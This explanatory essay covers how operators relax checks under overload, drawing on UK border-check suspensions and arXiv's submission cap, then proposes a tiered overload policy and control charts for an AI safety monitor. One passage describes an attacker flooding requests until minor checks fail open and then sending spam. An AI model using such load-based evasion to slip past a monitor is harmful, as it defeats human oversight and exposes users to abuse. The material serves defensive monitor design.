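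*An investigation into border security checks* (Vine, 2012) describes a 2007 policy that let officers relax their main check when congestion endangered passengers' health and safety. This check compared each traveller with the Warnings Index, a list of people of interest to the police and immigration officers. Officers first had to try to manage the flow with the port authority or the emergency services, and an inspector normally had to authorise the change. Even then, officers had to examine every passport and check every traveller from outside the European Economic Area (the EU and three of its neighbours).

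On paper this covers the trigger, the checks to keep and the authority, but nobody had agreed when a long queue became a danger to health. Vine counted 354 suspensions, most at ports in France where British officers check travellers before they cross. He thought this was too many, and probably more than ministers had expected. The records often didn't show whether staff had consulted the emergency services, so nobody could check whether they had met the condition.

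A newer check had no overload rule. Since 2009, officers had compared visa holders' fingerprints with those on their visa applications, to catch people using a false identity. Staff suspended this check 482 times between June 2010 and November 2011, 463 of them at Heathrow, mostly for between one and four hours. The former head of the Border Force told Vine he had allowed this because the Warnings Index policy already permitted suspensions for health and safety, but that policy did not cover visa holders. In May 2011 the Home Secretary expressly ruled out relaxing the fingerprint check, and Heathrow then suspended it another 106 times.

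The third case went wrong even though ministers had approved it. For 14 weeks in summer and autumn 2011, a pilot scheme let officers stop opening the chips in EEA passports and stop checking some EEA children against the Warnings Index. The Home Secretary's office wrote that this should not be routine and should happen only when queues "get beyond a reasonable length". Ports interpreted that phrase differently. At the 22 terminals Vine visited, staff used the measures 2,081 times, about once a day at each. The weekly reports to ministers left out how many people officers had refused entry, so ministers could not tell whether the pilot was letting more people through.

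Some suspensions were larger but easier to overlook. On certain Eurostar trains from Disneyland Paris and other French resorts, officers had not checked EEA travellers against the Warnings Index since 2007. About 500,000 people probably went unchecked. Officers considered these passengers low-risk, but Vine found no evidence that ministers had agreed to skip the checks. A log of suspensions at busy times would not have shown this exception, because it applied whether or not there was a queue.

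Vine himself warned against exaggerating the danger. Officers generally kept checking travellers against the Warnings Index when they relaxed other checks. Bastow, writing on a London School of Economics blog, estimates that the Index check was suspended for about 100 minutes a month across all ports, and argues that ports needed some way to cope with peaks. That is a fair defence of having a rule, but it doesn't excuse the missing records, which left the agency unable to show that the risk had been small.

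Several of Vine's recommendations would suit any operator. He recommended that ministers set the minimum checks, define health and safety grounds, decide who can authorise a suspension and receive a count of suspensions at least every quarter. He also asked the agency to review its queuing-time targets and staffing together with the checks. If managers have too few staff to check everyone and keep waits under 45 minutes, they will have to relax one of the two standards, usually the one that nobody measures.

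### Limiting arrivals instead

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals publish them, took another approach. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier, and these led to almost 9,000 support tickets. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), it announced a stricter limit on submissions from October 1 and called it a stopgap while it improved its moderation. The limit is two papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to every author, so large teams can take turns.

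The cap reduces the number of papers that moderators have to judge without changing the standard for accepting one. It is public and applies equally to everyone. But it has no trigger or end date, so it will stay in force even in a quiet month, and "stopgap" describes only what arXiv intends.

Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. She also points out that rejected papers count towards the limit. A researcher whose two papers are wrongly rejected on October 3 therefore has to wait until November to submit a third. A cap that counted only accepted papers would avoid this, but it would also let people submit any number of weak papers. A compromise would be to stop counting a rejected paper if an appeal succeeds.

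According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September. Because October has an extra day, the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Submissions had grown by nearly 3% a month on average over the previous two years. One month of data can't show whether the cap slowed that growth, and most of the growth may come from people who submit one or two papers each, whom the cap doesn't affect. To find out, arXiv could count how many people reached the limit in October and how many papers those people submitted in September.

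### A three-level policy for an AI monitor

An AI company can combine these approaches by keeping its most important checks fixed, postponing the rest for a limited time, and limiting arrivals when that time runs out.

Suppose a first stage that uses little compute scores every request to a model. It sends 1% of requests to a second stage because they might involve serious harm, such as an attack on a computer network, and another 3% because they might involve minor harm, such as spam. The second stage can run 1,000 checks a minute and runs the serious ones first.

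| Requests a minute | Serious checks needed | Minor checks needed | Minor checks postponed | Serious checks that cannot run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 300 | 900 | 200 | 0 |
| 60,000 | 600 | 1,800 | 1,400 | 0 |
| 110,000 | 1,100 | 3,300 | 3,300 | 100 |

The policy sets its levels by what the second stage can no longer do.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
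| Trigger, lasting five minutes | All checks together need over 85% of capacity | All checks together need over 100% | Serious checks alone need over 90% |
| What the company delays | Rescans of old traffic and other background work | Also the minor checks that don't fit, for up to 24 hours | Also all other minor checks, for up to 24 hours |
| What fails closed | Any check that cannot finish | Serious checks | Serious checks |
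| What may fail open | Nothing | Minor checks | Minor checks |
| Who authorises it | Nobody, because no standard changes | The duty manager | The head of safety |
| What the log records | Load, start and end | Also who approved it, each postponed check and its later result | Also each request refused because a check could not run |

Software can start Level 2 or 3 immediately, but the level should lapse after 15 minutes unless the named person confirms it. If it lapses, the company limits the number of requests it accepts. The company should return to a lower level only after load has stayed well below the trigger for a while, or the system will keep switching between levels.

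Because the company has promised to run each postponed check within 24 hours, it must limit how long a relaxation lasts. At ordinary traffic of 20,000 requests a minute, the second stage has room for 200 extra checks a minute, or 288,000 a day. The company might therefore end any relaxation after three hours or when 250,000 checks are waiting, whichever comes first. The queue reaches that number in just under three hours at 60,000 requests a minute, and in about 76 minutes at 110,000. Checks left over from an earlier relaxation count towards the total, so the company can't start afresh by stopping for a minute, as the EU's rule seems to allow. Once the limit is reached, the company must accept fewer requests from each user until it catches up.

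The manager who approves Level 2 should know how many violations are likely to reach users as a result. If 2% of the postponed checks would have found a violation, then at 60,000 requests a minute about 28 violations a minute reach users, or about 5,000 in three hours. The later checks show whether the 2% estimate was right. If the actual rate is 5%, the company should shorten the limit or move some kinds of case into the serious group.

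At every level, the company should keep sending replay cases and drawing its random sample of passed requests, because these tests are most informative during overload.

Users whose requests are refused because the check could not run should also be told that this is the reason and that they can try again, so they don't conclude that they broke a rule. Each month, the company can publish how many hours it spent at each overload level.

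Publishing more than that could help attackers. A spammer who knew the load above which minor checks fail open could send a flood of requests to reach it, then send the spam. Someone with a false passport could similarly choose an airport and an hour at which officers skip fingerprints. This is one reason to keep the serious checks fixed at every level. The company can also publish the existence of the levels and the monthly hours, but show the exact triggers only to auditors. Keeping the whole policy secret would remove most of its value, because outsiders could no longer tell a declared relaxation from unannounced drift.

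The monthly hours also show whether the relaxation has become routine. If Level 2 takes effect every week, the company needs to add capacity or lower its cap on requests.

### Watching the threshold at each level of load

Someone has to check that written rules are followed. Through proper oversight, senior managers could have discovered everything Vine found, but nobody had set up a way to analyse the suspensions. An operator can automate much of this analysis with a *control chart*, which the engineer Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s.

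The operator first chooses a number to plot every hour. For the AI monitor, this could be the first stage's applied threshold for serious cases, which is the score at which a request has an even chance of getting a second-stage check. The operator records this number over several weeks when it has confirmed that the system was working properly, then draws a line at the average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. If nothing changes and the variation follows a normal distribution, about three hours in 1,000 will fall outside the limits by chance, or roughly one every two weeks.

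The chart needs a separate line for each band of load. Suppose the threshold is meant to stay at 0.30 but normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Share of capacity in use | Average in the test weeks | Limits | This week's average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 85% | 0.30 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.30 | No alarm |
| 85% to 100% | 0.30 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.31 | No alarm |
| Over 100% | 0.30 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.36 | Alarm |

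If one hour in 20 is in the busiest band and the others stay near 0.30, the average for the whole week is only about 0.303, so a chart of weekly averages would not show the difference.

Some drift is too slow to cross the limits in a single hour. A common extra rule raises an alarm when eight points in a row fall on the same side of the average. This happens by chance about once in 255 points, so the rule helps the operator notice smaller shifts but also produces more false alarms.

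The same method works for the share of checks that don't finish. If the usual share is *p* and the monitor runs *n* checks an hour, the upper limit is

*p* + 3√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

With *p* = 0.1% and 48,000 checks an hour, the limit is 0.14%. Real systems usually vary more than this formula assumes, because one slow server can delay hundreds of checks at once. If the chart raises an alarm every day for no clear reason, the operator should set the limits from the hour-to-hour variation it has observed.

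Control charts detect changes, so they can't show that a standard was wrong from the start. U.S. Bank's alert caps stayed almost the same for years, so a control chart would have raised no alarm. The operator should therefore also mark on the chart the range that its benchmark permits, and treat a point outside that range as an alarm even if the number has been there for months.

Each alarm goes to a named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays. The monitor's alarm rule could give that person 15 minutes to answer. If a declared relaxation is in force, they check that the threshold is within the range the relaxation allows. Otherwise, they restore the threshold or declare a relaxation, and record which they did. If nobody answers, the system limits new requests, which inconveniences the company and so gives it a reason not to ignore the alarm.

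### What the law requires

Laws on AI and automated decisions require some of these records, but they generally don't mention load. The EES regulation, with its six-hour notice, is unusually specific.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to keep records. It requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their working life, including events that help identify risks or substantial modifications to the system. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Those organisations must monitor the systems and alert the provider and the authorities if they find certain risks. The high-risk list covers many of the gatekeepers in hospitals, schools and border posts, including systems that triage emergency patients, decide school admissions or assess asylum claims. It generally doesn't cover systems for detecting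 financial fraud or for ordinary content moderation.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for the uses on that list, so an operator should confirm the date for its own system. The Act also gives providers a reason to write overload rules early, because a change foreseen in the provider's original assessment does not count as a substantial modification. An unplanned change that affects compliance can count as one, and may require a new assessment.

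The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires online platforms to tell users why they removed a post and whether software made the decision. All but the smallest must publicly report the accuracy and error rate of their automated tools at least once a year. They may not decide users' complaints by software alone. A yearly error rate can easily hide a bad week, so a platform could meet the reporting duty without revealing that its standard changes with load.

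Under the EU's data protection law, people can ask for human review of significant decisions that software makes about them without human involvement, and for meaningful information about the logic behind those decisions. If the threshold was higher on the day of the decision, the operator would have to disclose that to answer honestly, and it can do so only if it kept a record. But these rights depend on someone asking, and people whom a monitor wrongly passed have no reason to ask.

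California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Large developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer that temporarily raised a monitor's threshold would probably not have to publish or report the change unless its framework had promised a fixed threshold or the change had led to an incident.

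An operator that keeps only the legally required records will miss some kinds of drift. With only six months of logs, for example, it can't tell whether it treated this December's peak the same way as last December's. Keeping the hourly thresholds, load figures and overload declarations for at least two years takes little storage and doesn't require keeping anyone's messages.
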